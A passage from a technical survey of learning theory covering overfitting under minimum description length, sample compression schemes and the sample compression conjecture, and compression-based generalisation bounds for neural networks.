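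For the shortest program it is tempered. Suppose a computable rule determines the labels, and noise then flips each one with probability R*, regardless of the input. As the sample grows, the test error of the shortest fitting program approaches exactly

2R*(1 − R*).

At 10% noise this error is 18%, nearly twice that of the true rule. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, behaves the same way.

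The noise does harm because a program that contains the true rule and a list of exceptions needs many bits. New inputs would almost never be on the list, so the program's test error would stay at 10%. But the list has to identify the inputs, and telling 1,000 random inputs apart takes about 20 bits each, so 100 exceptions take about 2,000 bits.

A shorter code combines the true rule with a pseudo-random function that reverses the rule's answer on 10% of inputs. If 100 of 1,000 labels are noisy, the chance that such a function reverses exactly those labels is 2^(−1,000 × H(0.1)), or about 2^(−469). Among slightly more than 2^469 such functions, one will probably do it, and naming it takes about 469 bits plus a term that grows only logarithmically with m. But the function also reverses 10% of the answers on new inputs. The program is then wrong on 18% of new labels, made up of 9% where the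 label is noisy and the function leaves the answer alone, and 9% where the label is clean and the function reverses the answer.

Manoj and Srebro show that the shortest program must behave like this even if it looks quite different. Any program that fits the labels must contain about 469 bits of information about the noise. The shortest one contains hardly any more than that, so it can hold almost no information about which inputs were in the sample. Since it disagrees with the true rule on 10% of the training inputs, it must also disagree on about 10% of new inputs.

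If the noise may depend on the input, they prove only an upper limit:

1 − 2^(−H(R*)).

This is the unrounded Occam bound for a program of m × H(R*) bits without training errors. The table compares the two formulas.

| Error of the best program, R* | Limit under random label noise | Upper limit for any kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
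| 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 30% | 42.0% | 45.7% |

The error can also be lower than under random label noise. If 20% of inputs, recognisable from their first bit, have coin-flip labels and the rest have clean ones, the best possible error is 10%. The shortest fitting program approaches it, because any prediction on a coin-flip input is wrong half the time. Manoj and Srebro don't know whether any problem makes the shortest program's error higher than the curve for random label noise.

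Their learner is impractical to run because the program they construct searches every function of a certain size for a suitable pseudo-random one, which takes doubly exponential time. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the fastest program or the smallest neural network that fits the data. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) partly fills this gap. It proves tempered overfitting for the network with the fewest weights that fits the data, among networks of a fixed depth whose units output 0 or 1, when the labels also came from such a network before noise was added.

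### Weighting the two parts of the code

MDL counts a bit of the classifier's name the same as a bit of corrections. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, put a weight λ on the name and chose the classifier with the smallest value of

λ × ℓ(c) + log₂ C(m, k),

among those with a training error of at most 50%. Ordinary MDL has λ = 1. As λ approaches 0, the rule turns into choosing the shortest classifier that fits every label.

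The relative-entropy bound shows how badly this can go. A classifier with a low training error p and a higher test error R must have a name of roughly m × kl(p‖R)/ln 2 bits or more, since the bound would otherwise fail. The best classifier's weighted message is about m × H(R*) bits once the sample is large enough for its name not to matter. The rule can therefore select a classifier with test error R only if some p satisfies

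λ × kl(p‖R)/ln 2 + H(p) ≤ H(R*).

The largest such R is the worst limiting error for that weight. For λ up to 1, the left-hand side is smallest at p = 0, which gives R = 1 − 2^(−H(R*)/λ). Zhu and Srebro prove that some problems come arbitrarily close to this limit. Their construction resembles Grünwald and Langford's, but it has no easy and hard examples, and each bad classifier's errors are independent across examples. For λ = 1 and R* = 20%, this construction raises the worst-case error from 36% to 39%.

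With R* = 10%, the formula gives the following values.

| Weight λ | Worst limiting test error | Training error of the selected classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 27.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 7.8% |

A test error above 50% is possible because a code may contain classifiers that are worse than guessing, and one of them may fit the sample by chance. The value for λ = 0 doesn't contradict the 27.8% limit of Manoj and Srebro, because a general-purpose programming language always has a fairly short program that fits the noise, while an arbitrary code may not.

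To reach R* in the worst case, the weight λ has to grow with the sample size m, but more slowly than m/log m. Zhu and Srebro bound the excess over R* by a sum of terms, two of which explain the trade-off. The overfitting term is proportional to 1/λ. The other reflects the bits needed to specify the best classifier, c₀, and is proportional to λ × (ℓ(c₀) + log₂ m)/m. The two balance when λ is about √(m/(ℓ(c₀) + log₂ m)). For a 20-bit classifier, this is about 6 with 1,000 examples and about 50 with 100,000.

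Too large a λ also does damage. Suppose a code has only two classifiers, a good one with weight 0.1 and a poor one with weight 0.9. The good one's name is about 3.2 bits longer. If λ is more than 10m, this adds over 30m bits to its score, while its lower training error can save at most m bits. The rule therefore always picks the poor classifier, whose test error may be close to 50%. The rule's behaviour for λ between m/log m and 10m is unknown.

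Ordinary MDL does better when label noise is random and doesn't depend on the input. Its error then approaches R* on every fixed problem as the sample grows. But Zhu and Srebro show that at every sample size, the error on some such problem is still clearly above R*, and that the worst-case error is at most 2R*(1 − R*) in the limit.

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, extended the analysis to distributions over classifiers. Their rule replaces the name's length with the divergence KL(Q‖P), and the worst limiting error follows the same curve. With λ = 1, the rule is equivalent to estimating the noise rate from the data and then applying Bayes' rule. A prior on the noise rate that does not depend on the sample size m also gives λ = 1 in the limit, so a larger λ requires a prior that changes with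 m. For the full Bayesian method, which also averages over noise rates, they prove that the worst case is at least as bad, but they do not establish whether a growing λ fixes this.

### What to minimise

With noisy labels, the quantity to minimise is the additive bound, not the total code length. Suppose the best table in the running example makes 100 errors on 1,000 examples, and that naming it and correcting its errors takes 498 bits. Suppose also that a larger book contains 2^450 classifiers, each with a test error of 26%, that make their mistakes independently. Some of them will almost certainly fit all 1,000 labels by luck, and naming one takes 450 bits. Minimising the code length therefore selects a classifier with a test error of 26%. The relative-entropy bound is 16.4% for the table and 27.0% for the lucky classifier, so minimising the bound selects the table.

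To remove one training error, MDL accepts more extra bits in a classifier's name than the additive square-root bound does, and the difference widens as the sample grows. At a training error of 10%, MDL accepts up to 3.2 extra bits per error removed, whatever the sample size, so a learner with enough classifiers to search through can fit noise. For a 20-bit classifier, the bound allows only 0.5 bits per error with 1,000 examples and 0.05 with 100,000. Relative to training errors, it therefore weights name length 6 times as heavily as MDL does with 1,000 examples and 60 times as heavily with 100,000, close to the weights that balance Zhu and Srebro's two terms.

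A learner can thus keep the two-part code and multiply the length of the classifier's name by a weight of order √m, or choose the weight by its error on held-out data. The weight matters much less if some classifier in the code makes no errors on the true distribution. H(R*) is then zero, and every constant weight above zero leads to a test error of zero in the limit. The shortest classifier that fits the labels is a good choice in this case.

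Researchers still propose the unweighted sum. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) recommends training to minimise the code length of the network plus that of the data given the network. The inconsistency theorem doesn't apply directly, because the network's output probabilities can vary with the input, so its code need not assume the same noise everywhere. But if those probabilities can't match the real noise, the unweighted sum no longer has the protection of a correct noise model.

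## 1986–2026: describing a classifier by a few of its training examples

The codes so far describe a classifier in bits. In 1986 Littlestone and Warmuth proposed describing it by a few of the training examples instead. If those examples are enough to rebuild the classifier, the rest of the training data can serve as a test set, provided the bound accounts for the choice of which examples to keep.

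### Four points fix a rectangle

Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and the label is 1 inside some unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides and 0 outside it. A simple learning algorithm returns the smallest such rectangle that contains every positive example (training example with label 1). This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it contains no negative examples and fits the whole sample. Its sides pass through the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples. These four points are enough to redraw the rectangle and label all the other training inputs correctly.

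A sample compression scheme consists of two functions, both fixed before the data arrive. The compression function picks at most s of the m training examples and may add up to b bits of side information. The reconstruction function turns the kept examples and the bits into a classifier. Whenever some classifier in a given class fits the sample, the rebuilt classifier must label all m examples correctly, though it need not belong to the class. In the basic version, s and b don't depend on m.

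Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, point out that this differs from ordinary data compression, because the four points can't be used to recover the locations of the other points, only their labels once the locations are known. Another of their examples is a class of unions of n intervals on a line. The compression function scans from left to right and keeps the first positive example, then the next negative one, then the next positive one, and so on. It keeps at most 2n examples, which is the VC dimension of the class.

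Side information is useful when the kept examples alone don't determine the classifier. For a union of two rectangles, the scheme keeps eight points, and the side information specifies which four belong to each rectangle.

### The bound of 1986

If we choose s = 4 positions in a sample of 1,000 in advance, say 3, 17, 240 and 801, and rebuild a classifier from the examples at those positions, the other 996 examples are independent of the classifier. If its test error is above ε, it labels all 996 correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^996.

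A compression function sees all the data before it chooses, but it has to end up with one of the C(m, s) possible sets of positions and one of the 2^b possible bit strings. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all these combinations. The scheme therefore returns a classifier with test error above ε with probability at most C(m, s) × 2^b × (1 − ε)^(m−s). Setting this equal to δ and rounding as in the Occam bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

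R ≤ (ln C(m, s) + b ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / (m − s).

Suppose a scheme keeps 10 examples out of 1,000 and uses no side bits. Specifying which 10 takes 78 bits, as many as locating 10 errors took in Vapnik's message. At δ = 0.05 the bound is 5.7%, the same as the Occam bound for a 78-bit classifier, so each kept example counts for about 8 bits of codeword.

For the rectangle, s is 4 and the bound is 2.8%. The class of rectangles has VC dimension 4, and Vapnik's VC formula gives 13.3% for a rectangle that makes no training errors. For two rectangles, Littlestone and Warmuth let the side information specify any order of the eight points. There are 40,320 orders, so specifying one takes 15.3 bits, and the bound is 5.9%. If the scheme keeps no examples and sends only bits, the formula becomes the Occam bound.

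The proof does not use the VC dimension, so the rebuilt classifiers may come from a class of infinite VC dimension. The proof does require a fixed number of kept examples. Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor (2004), in *PAC-Bayesian Compression Bounds on the Prediction Error of Learning Algorithms for Classification*, let the number vary by dividing δ equally among all m possible sizes. This adds ln m to the numerator and raises the bound for 10 kept examples from 5.7% to 6.4%. If the order of the kept examples matters, m^s replaces C(m, s) and the bound is 8.0%.

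They also suggest guessing beforehand what fraction p of the examples the scheme will keep, and weighting the possible sets accordingly. If the scheme keeps 10 examples, a correct guess of 1% gives a bound of 6.0%, while a guess of 10% gives 13.2%. Their printed formula rounds 1/(m − s) up to 2/m, which roughly doubles these figures. They call s/m a compression coefficient, but it measures compression in examples, whereas Vapnik's K(T) measures it in bits.

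### Training errors and support vectors

Littlestone and Warmuth handled training errors by adding the mislabelled examples to the kept set, with side information to tell the two kinds apart. Graepel and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality on the m − s remaining examples instead. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ (m/(m − s)) × R̂ + √((ln C(m, s) + 2 ln m + ln 1/δ) / (2(m − s))).

The term 2 ln m allows for not knowing in advance how many examples the scheme will keep or how many errors it will make. For 10 kept examples and 10 errors out of 1,000, this bound, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, is again the loosest, at 19.9%. Littlestone and Warmuth's method, with the same allowance, gives 12.7%. The relative-entropy bound, applied to the 990 remaining examples, gives 9.3%.

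Support vector machines fit this framework because the support vectors alone determine the hyperplane, regardless of their order. A classifier that uses few training examples doesn't always fit. Graepel and colleagues mention the relevance vector machine, whose predictions depend on only a few training inputs, but retraining on those inputs doesn't recover its weights.

The perceptron, an older algorithm for linear classifiers, does qualify as a compression scheme. It goes through the examples repeatedly and adjusts its hyperplane only when it mislabels one. Rerunning it on just the examples that caused adjustments, in the same order, gives the same final hyperplane. If all inputs lie within a distance r of the origin and some hyperplane through the origin separates them with margin ρ, the perceptron makes at most (r/ρ)² adjustments, even in a space with infinitely many dimensions, so it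 keeps at most (r/ρ)² examples. When r/ρ is 10, this limit is 100 examples, and the bound of Graepel and colleagues is 18.7% at m = 10,000 and vacuous at m = 1,000.

Their result was awkward for support vector machines, which theorists had justified by their wide margins. Whenever a wide margin exists, every hyperplane the perceptron finds also has a low upper bound on its error. This bound was usually tighter than the margin bounds then available for the support vector machine itself.

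### Stable schemes

The term ln C(m, s) grows with the sample. For 10 kept examples it is 54 at m = 1,000 and 100 at m = 100,000, so the bound shrinks more slowly than 1/m. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound without this growth for stable schemes. In a stable scheme, deleting training examples that the compression function didn't keep never changes the classifier. The rectangle scheme is stable because deleting an interior point doesn't move any side. Support vector machines are also stable.

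The following argument shows why stability helps. Divide the sample into 2s blocks of equal size. The s kept examples lie in at most s of the blocks, so some s blocks contain them all. By stability, running the scheme on those blocks alone gives the same classifier. The other half of the sample is independent of a classifier trained on those blocks, and the classifier labels all of it correctly. The union bound now only has to cover the choices of s blocks out of 2s, and their number doesn't depend on m. With probability at least 1 − δ,

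R ≤ (2/m) × (ln C(2s, s) + ln 1/δ).

With 10 kept examples there are 20 blocks and 184,756 ways to choose half of them, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000. The drawback is that only half the sample serves as a test set.

| Training examples | Any scheme, 10 kept | Stable scheme, 10 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.103% | 0.030% |

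For the rectangle, stability lowers the bound at 1,000 examples from 2.8% to 1.4%.

In D dimensions, D + 1 support vectors are always enough to fix the hyperplane. When a hyperplane separates the classes, the number of examples a support vector machine needs to reach a test error of ε with probability 1 − δ is therefore at most proportional to D/ε + (1/ε) ln 1/δ. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had essentially asked in 1974 whether this bound holds. No learning algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Other algorithms that return a classifier consistent with the training data can need an extra factor of log 1/ε.

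Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved the corresponding result for margins. If a support vector machine separates the data, its test error is at most a constant times ((r/ρ)² + ln 1/δ)/m, which again matches the best possible rate. They proved the same bound for the final hyperplane of a perceptron that runs through the data until it makes no mistakes. Earlier margin bounds for the support vector machine all had an extra logarithm.

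Their results also cover stable schemes that make training errors, such as a version of nearest-neighbour classification that keeps only some of the training examples. It goes through the examples in order and keeps each one that is farther than a fixed distance from every example already kept. A new input receives the majority label among the training examples that have the same nearest kept point. Leaving out the terms with δ, the gap between training and test error is at most of order √(R̂ × s/m) + s/m, where s is the number of kept points.

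A procedure called Pick-to-Learn can turn almost any training method into a stable scheme. It starts with a default classifier, then repeatedly adds the example on which the classifier does worst to the training set and retrains, stopping when the classifier gets all the remaining examples right. The scheme is stable because deleting an example that was never picked changes none of the picks. If the procedure stops after picking 50 of 1,000 examples, the bound for a stable scheme is 15.3%, including an allowance for not knowing in advance how many examples would be picked, compared with 21.6% for the ordinary bound.

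### Examples against bits

A code whose words have at most ℓ bits can describe fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) classifiers. A few kept examples can specify any classifier in an infinite class, because an input can be a real number of unlimited precision and the bound does not increase with the number of digits. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* gives the example of thresholds on a line, where the scheme keeps the smallest positive example and assigns label 1 to every input at or above it. When the scheme keeps one of 1,000 examples, the bound is 1.0%, or 0.7% using stability. As with Blum and Langford's codes, the bound does not depend on how close together the inputs are.

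When a short code does exist, describing a classifier by examples takes more bits. Floyd and Warmuth show how to build a scheme for any finite class from the halving algorithm, which predicts each label by a majority vote of the remaining classifiers and, after every mistake, discards those that voted wrongly. Each mistake removes at least half of them, so a code book of 2^20 classifiers allows at most 20 mistakes. The examples that caused the mistakes determine which classifiers are left, so they are enough to rebuild the final vote. But choosing 20 examples out of 1,000 takes 138 bits and gives a bound of 10.1%, while naming a fitting classifier directly takes 20 bits and gives 1.7%.

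### Whether every learnable class can be compressed

A class with a scheme of fixed size is learnable. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth asked whether that size can always be O(d), meaning at most a constant times d. The claim that it can is now called the sample compression conjecture.

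The size can't be much smaller than d, because the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and each of the 2^d labellings needs its own message so that the receiver can tell them apart. With d = 20 there are 1,048,576 labellings, but only 583,569 ways to keep at most five labelled examples, so a scheme without side bits needs at least six. *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (2026) recounts that, in general, every class needs at least d/5 examples and some classes need d.

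For many structured classes, d examples are also enough. One such family is the intersection-closed classes. Rectangles belong to this family because the overlap of two rectangles is again a rectangle, and so every set of positive examples has a smallest rectangle around it. Floyd and Warmuth found schemes of size d for maximum classes, which contain as many labellings of any finite set of inputs as their VC dimension allows.

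The first compression schemes for arbitrary classes, from 1995, used boosting, which combines the votes of many weak classifiers. These schemes kept O(d log m) examples plus some side information, so their size grew with the sample.

About twenty years later, Moran and Yehudayoff removed the dependence on m in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*. For any weighting of the sample, a learner can use some O(d) of the examples to find a classifier with weighted error below one third. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture of such classifiers then errs less than one third of the time on every example. A short list of classifiers can be drawn from this mixture so that their majority vote fits the whole sample. The scheme keeps the O(d) examples used to find each classifier on the list.

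The scheme's weakness is the length of the list, which depends on the dual VC dimension d*. This is the largest number of classifiers whose outputs can form every possible pattern as the input varies. Because d* can be almost as large as 2^(d+1), or about 2 million for d = 20, the size of the scheme is 2^O(d).

Floyd and Warmuth had suggested another route, enlarging an arbitrary class into a maximum class or into one of the broader family of extremal classes, which also have compression schemes as small as their VC dimension. In 2024 Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that this can't work in general. An extremal class of VC dimension v has a dual VC dimension of at most 2v + 1, and enlarging a class never reduces its dual VC dimension. So if a class of VC dimension d has a dual VC dimension d* exponential in d, any extremal class containing it must also have a VC dimension exponential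 in d.

### The scheme of November 2026

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* proves that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) side bits are enough for every class of VC dimension d. Like Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme, the new scheme rebuilds the classifier as a vote. It is smaller because it uses a shorter description of which classifiers take part.

Sender and receiver first agree on an order of all the classifiers in the class. (The proof treats the class as finite, and a standard argument extends the result to infinite classes.) The sender picks a set W of inputs from the sample and sends them without their labels. These inputs divide the class into cells, each consisting of the classifiers that agree on all of W. For example, three inputs on a line divide the thresholds into four cells. The first classifier in each cell, by the agreed order, represents that cell in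 the vote. If W contains |W| inputs, a class of VC dimension d has at most (|W| + 1)^d cells, and a modest number of inputs can specify a very large panel of voters.

The sender must also convey the weights of the votes. Suppose that some weighting gives, for each example in the sample, at most a quarter of the total weight to the representatives that get it wrong. The sender starts with equal weights, finds the example on which the weighted vote does worst, reduces the weight of every representative that got it wrong, and repeats. After about 8d log₂(|W| + 1) rounds, the average of the weights over all rounds gives a vote that is right on every example. The receiver can repeat this calculation from the labelled examples used in the rounds, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights themselves. There are O(d log d) of these examples, and the side bits record their order.

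The harder part is finding a set W whose representatives are good enough. The proof starts with all the weight on one classifier that fits the sample, and with W empty, so there is a single cell. The first classifier in that cell may be a very poor one. Each round then has two steps:

- The weight moves towards earlier classifiers within each cell, as far as a small extra error allowance permits. The error on any example never exceeds 1/16.
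- If adding one last batch of inputs to W would leave the representatives with at least a quarter of the total weight, the process adds the batch and stops. Otherwise it adds O(d log d) inputs that split the cells further.

At the end, the representatives have at least 1/4 of the weight and the whole mixture errs at most 1/16 of the time, so the representatives alone err at most 1/4 of the time, as the vote requires.

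The proof bounds the number of rounds by tracking the entropy of the cells' weights, roughly the number of bits needed to identify the cell containing a randomly drawn classifier. The first step leaves the entropy unchanged, and every split raises it by at least 1/128 of a bit. The entropy is at most d log₂(|W| + 1), which grows only logarithmically with |W|, so the process ends after O(d log d) rounds. Each round adds O(d log d) inputs, and the final batch contains at most O(d² log² d), so the scheme has size O(d² log² d).

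The first step finds the splitting inputs through a game. Two players each redistribute the weight within the cells, and the player whose randomly drawn classifier comes earlier in the order wins. At equilibrium, only the error limits prevent weight from moving to earlier classifiers. The examples where those limits bind are the ones on which early and late classifiers disagree, so adding a few of them to W separates the two.

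A multi-agent system called Cogentic, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof without human hints. It was prompted to resolve the conjecture fully or, failing that, to prove a polynomial or subexponential bound. Its first scheme had size about d^16, and later ones had size d^6, d^3, d² log³ d and finally d² log² d. The computation cost about $344. The human authors then simplified the proof.

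The result describes how the size grows with d, but its constants are enormous. For d = 20, the proof's upper bound on the size of W is more than 5 trillion inputs, so it gives no useful error bound for samples of ordinary size. Even with small constants, a scheme of size d² would guarantee a test error of ε only after about d²/ε examples, ignoring logarithms, while the best learning algorithms need about d/ε. The scheme also comes with no bound on how long compression takes.

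Sample compression extends to noisy labels. The learner finds the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors and compresses only the examples that classifier labels correctly. The classifier rebuilt from the compressed set also labels all of those examples correctly, so it makes no more errors on the full sample than the original one.

### Proper schemes and the linear bound

A weighted vote of half-planes is usually not a half-plane. In the same month, Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that every class of VC dimension d has a proper scheme, meaning one that always returns a member of the class. The scheme's size is 2^O(d), counting both examples and side bits. The proof uses a majority vote only as an intermediate guess at the labels. Either some available classifier in the class fits the sample, or the guess is wrong somewhere on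 a small set of test points. In the second case, restricting the class to classifiers with the right labels on those points lowers its VC dimension on the sample. This can happen at most d times before some classifier fits.

Bousquet and colleagues note that for some classes, every algorithm restricted to members of the class needs an extra factor of log 1/ε in its number of examples. These classes have no stable proper scheme of fixed size, because such a scheme would avoid the extra factor.

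No one has proved that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme of size O(d), but no known class needs more than d labelled examples. For schemes that keep only the inputs, without their labels, Pálvölgyi and Tardos found a class of VC dimension 2 that needs three inputs.

Two papers have claimed to settle the conjecture. *Optimally compressing VC classes* (2022), by Zachary Chase, announced a scheme of size d for every class, but the version that replaced it a day later is empty. Liu and Li (2026) made a similar claim in March 2026 and dropped it in their April revision. The revised paper, *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, compresses only a complete classifier on a finite set of inputs. The sender may then choose any inputs, whereas a sample compression scheme must choose from those in the sample.

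The revised proof also has a gap. It repeatedly looks for d labelled inputs that fit exactly one of the remaining classifiers, and it assumes that such inputs always exist. A small class usually named after Warmuth is a counterexample. It has five inputs arranged in a circle and ten classifiers. Five of the classifiers assign label 1 to two neighbouring inputs, and the other five assign it to two neighbours and the input opposite them. No three inputs receive all eight labellings, so d is 2. But any two labelled inputs that fit one of the classifiers also fit at least one other, so the procedure fails at its first step, though the claim about teaching may still be true.

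### Where the converse fails

With more than two labels, learnable classes don't always have schemes of fixed size. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* describes three cases:

- If there are infinitely many possible labels, some learnable classes need schemes that grow with the sample, at a rate close to log m. Pabbaraju constructed one that is as simple as possible by the DS dimension, the measure that takes over the role of the VC dimension for such problems.
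- If classifiers may leave some inputs without a label, there are learnable classes of VC dimension 1 without any scheme of bounded size. Such classifiers arise, for instance, when a margin condition excludes inputs near the boundary.
- If there are three labels and the learner may answer with a list of two, some learnable classes have no list-valued scheme of bounded size.

With two labels, a class is learnable only if training errors converge to test errors for all its classifiers at once. This is not true with infinitely many labels, where a learner can succeed even if, at every sample size, some classifiers in the class fit the sample perfectly but predict badly.

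## 2017–2026: compressing trained neural networks

Neural networks raise a similar difficulty when there are only two or ten labels. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit a training set perfectly even when every label is random. These networks have more weights than training images, so they can memorise the labels. When trained on the true labels, the same networks label new images well. Lotfi and colleagues point out that classical measures such as VC dimension don't explain why.

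No bound that depends only on the architecture, the sample size and the training error can explain why trained networks generalise. If one copy of a network is trained on true labels and another on random labels, and neither makes a training error, such a bound is the same for both. With ten classes, the copy trained on random labels is wrong on 90% of new examples, so the bound must be at least 90% for the copy trained on true labels too. A network that can fit every labelling of its m training inputs has VC dimension at least m, and Vapnik's VC bound is then about 680%.

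A bound based on description length can separate the two copies, provided that the good one has a much shorter description.

### How short the description must be

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The additive bound applies to it unchanged, because the proof only counts errors. For a network with ten million weights, storing each weight as a 32-bit number gives a description of 320 million bits and a square-root term of about 4,700 percentage points. A 5,000-bit description of the same network would reduce the term to 19 points. The table gives more values at δ = 0.05.

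| Description length in bits | Square-root term, in points | Relative-entropy bound with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000,000 | 4,710 | 100% |
| 166,000 | 107 | 90.0% |
| 50,000 | 58.9 | 50.0% |
| 5,000 | 18.6 | 6.7% |
| 500 | 5.9 | 0.7% |

The second row is the break-even point. With ten classes, a label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. Guessing is wrong 90% of the time, and the relative-entropy bound reaches 90% when the description is about as long as the list of labels, just as it reached 50% with two classes. For the bound to beat guessing, a ten-million-weight network has to be compressed to less than one bit for every 60 weights.

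### The first useful numbers

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an error bound better than guessing on a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They used a PAC-Bayes bound rather than encoding a single network. After ordinary training, they searched for a distribution Q around the trained weights that covered a large volume of weight settings with low error. A wide Q has a small divergence from the prior, because the sender gets back the bits that would have singled out one setting. Their bound was 16.1%, and Rivasplata and colleagues later reduced it to 2.2%. Both figures apply to a network drawn at random from Q.

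In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed a compression approach for neural networks. If small changes to a network's weights barely affect its output, the weights can be replaced with a coarser, shorter description, for example by random projection. Wenda Zhou and colleagues then measured the size of an actual compressed file. They pruned a network, rounded the remaining weights, and computed a bound from the file size and random noise added to the weights. Their bound on the error for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% error for guessing. It was the first ImageNet bound below 100%. On three smaller data sets, where guessing gives 90% error, the bounds were 46% for MNIST, 91.6% for Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and 100% for CIFAR-10.

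### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues trained the network so that it had few free numbers to describe from the start, whereas pruning cuts down a full set of trained weights. Their method builds on a 2018 experiment in which Chunyuan Li and colleagues tested how few directions a network needs to move in during training to solve a task.

Training begins from random weights θ₀. Ordinary training can change each weight separately. Here the weights are always

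θ = θ₀ + A w,

where A is a random matrix, fixed in advance, and w is a short list of D numbers. Training adjusts only w. The sender and receiver both have θ₀ and A, since neither depends on the data, so the message only has to convey w.

Using a full random matrix for A is impractical, because with ten million weights and D = 1,000 it has ten billion entries. Lotfi and colleagues instead built A as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, which in this example would have about 100,000 entries each. Every entry of A is the product of one entry from each. Networks trained this way did as well as with a full random matrix, in a small fraction of the time. For training from scratch, the best results came from adding a second matrix that acts only on the final layer and on the normalisation layers, whose few weights strongly affect accuracy.

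The next step rounds each of the D numbers in w to the nearest of J allowed values, or levels. Training adjusts the levels together with w. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot adjust w through it. The standard trick, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened.

Some levels occur more often than others. Arithmetic coding exploits this, and encodes the whole list in at most ⌈D × H⌉ + 2 bits, where H is the entropy of the level frequencies. The receiver also needs the J levels, at 16 bits each, and how often each occurs, at ⌈log₂ D⌉ bits each. The total is

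ℓ = ⌈D × H⌉ + J × (16 + ⌈log₂ D⌉) + 2.

Suppose that D = 1,000 and J = 7, half of the numbers take one level, and the other six levels share the rest equally. Then H is 2.29 bits, the list takes 2,295 bits and the levels take 182. Marking where the message ends takes about 2 log₂ ℓ more bits, here 23, for a total of 2,500. Storing the numbers in 32 bits each would take 32,000 bits.

A larger D lets the network fit the training data better but lengthens the message. Lotfi and colleagues chose the D and other settings that gave the lowest bound. Their best message was 0.38 kilobytes for MNIST and 46.3 kilobytes for ImageNet, compared with 6.23 and 358 kilobytes for Zhou and colleagues.

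The table gives their bounds at 95% confidence, next to the best earlier bounds whose priors also didn't use the training data. Except for ImageNet, the earlier figures come from the method of María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and Lotfi and colleagues either computed or quoted them.

| Data set | Error of guessing | Best earlier bound | Subspace bound | Subspace bound after pretraining on other data |
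|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

In the last column, θ₀ is a network already trained on a different data set (ImageNet for the two CIFAR benchmarks) instead of a random one, and the message describes only how the new network differs from it. This difference is small if the old task resembles the new one.

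The bounds are valid but far above the networks' real error rates. The ImageNet bound is especially weak. The 46.3-kilobyte message is about 380,000 bits, or 0.3 bits per training image. At that length the relative-entropy bound is about 93.5% for a network that mislabels about 73% of its training images. A more accurate network would have needed a longer message, and the bound would have been worse.

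### Priors that have seen some of the data

For the same data sets, Lotfi and colleagues also report much lower bounds of 1.4% for MNIST, 16.6% for CIFAR-10, 44.4% for CIFAR-100 and 40.9% for ImageNet. To get these, they split the training set in two. They train a network without restrictions on the first part and use it as θ₀. They then train in a subspace on the second part and compute the bound from that part only. The theorem applies because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

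They argue against reading much into these numbers. When they let the method choose the dimension D, it chose a very small one, and the second round of training changed the network little or not at all. The divergence from the prior was then close to zero, apart from the few bits that name D. What remained was

R ≤ R̂ + √((ln(Wm/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1)),

where W is the number of weights, and R̂ and m refer to the second part of the data only. This is nearly the bound one gets by testing a finished network on held-out examples. With ten million weights and 10,000 held-out examples, the square root is 3.9 points, and Hoeffding's inequality for a single network fixed in advance gives 1.2. They checked this against published results. Earlier data-dependent bounds on CIFAR-10 were no better, or not much better, than a plain held-out test of a network trained on a small part of the data.

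All the learning that matters happened on the first part of the data, and the bound puts no limit on how complicated that learning was. The 16.6% bound is a much stronger guarantee than the 58.2% one, but Lotfi and colleagues prefer the 58.2% bound as an explanation of why the network generalises, because it counts everything the network took from the training data. Such a bound also corresponds to a code that shortens the training labels, unlike a bound with a data-dependent prior. The same reservation applies in milder form to the last column of the table, which counts the information used to adapt the pretrained network but not to pretrain it.

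### Destroying the structure in the data

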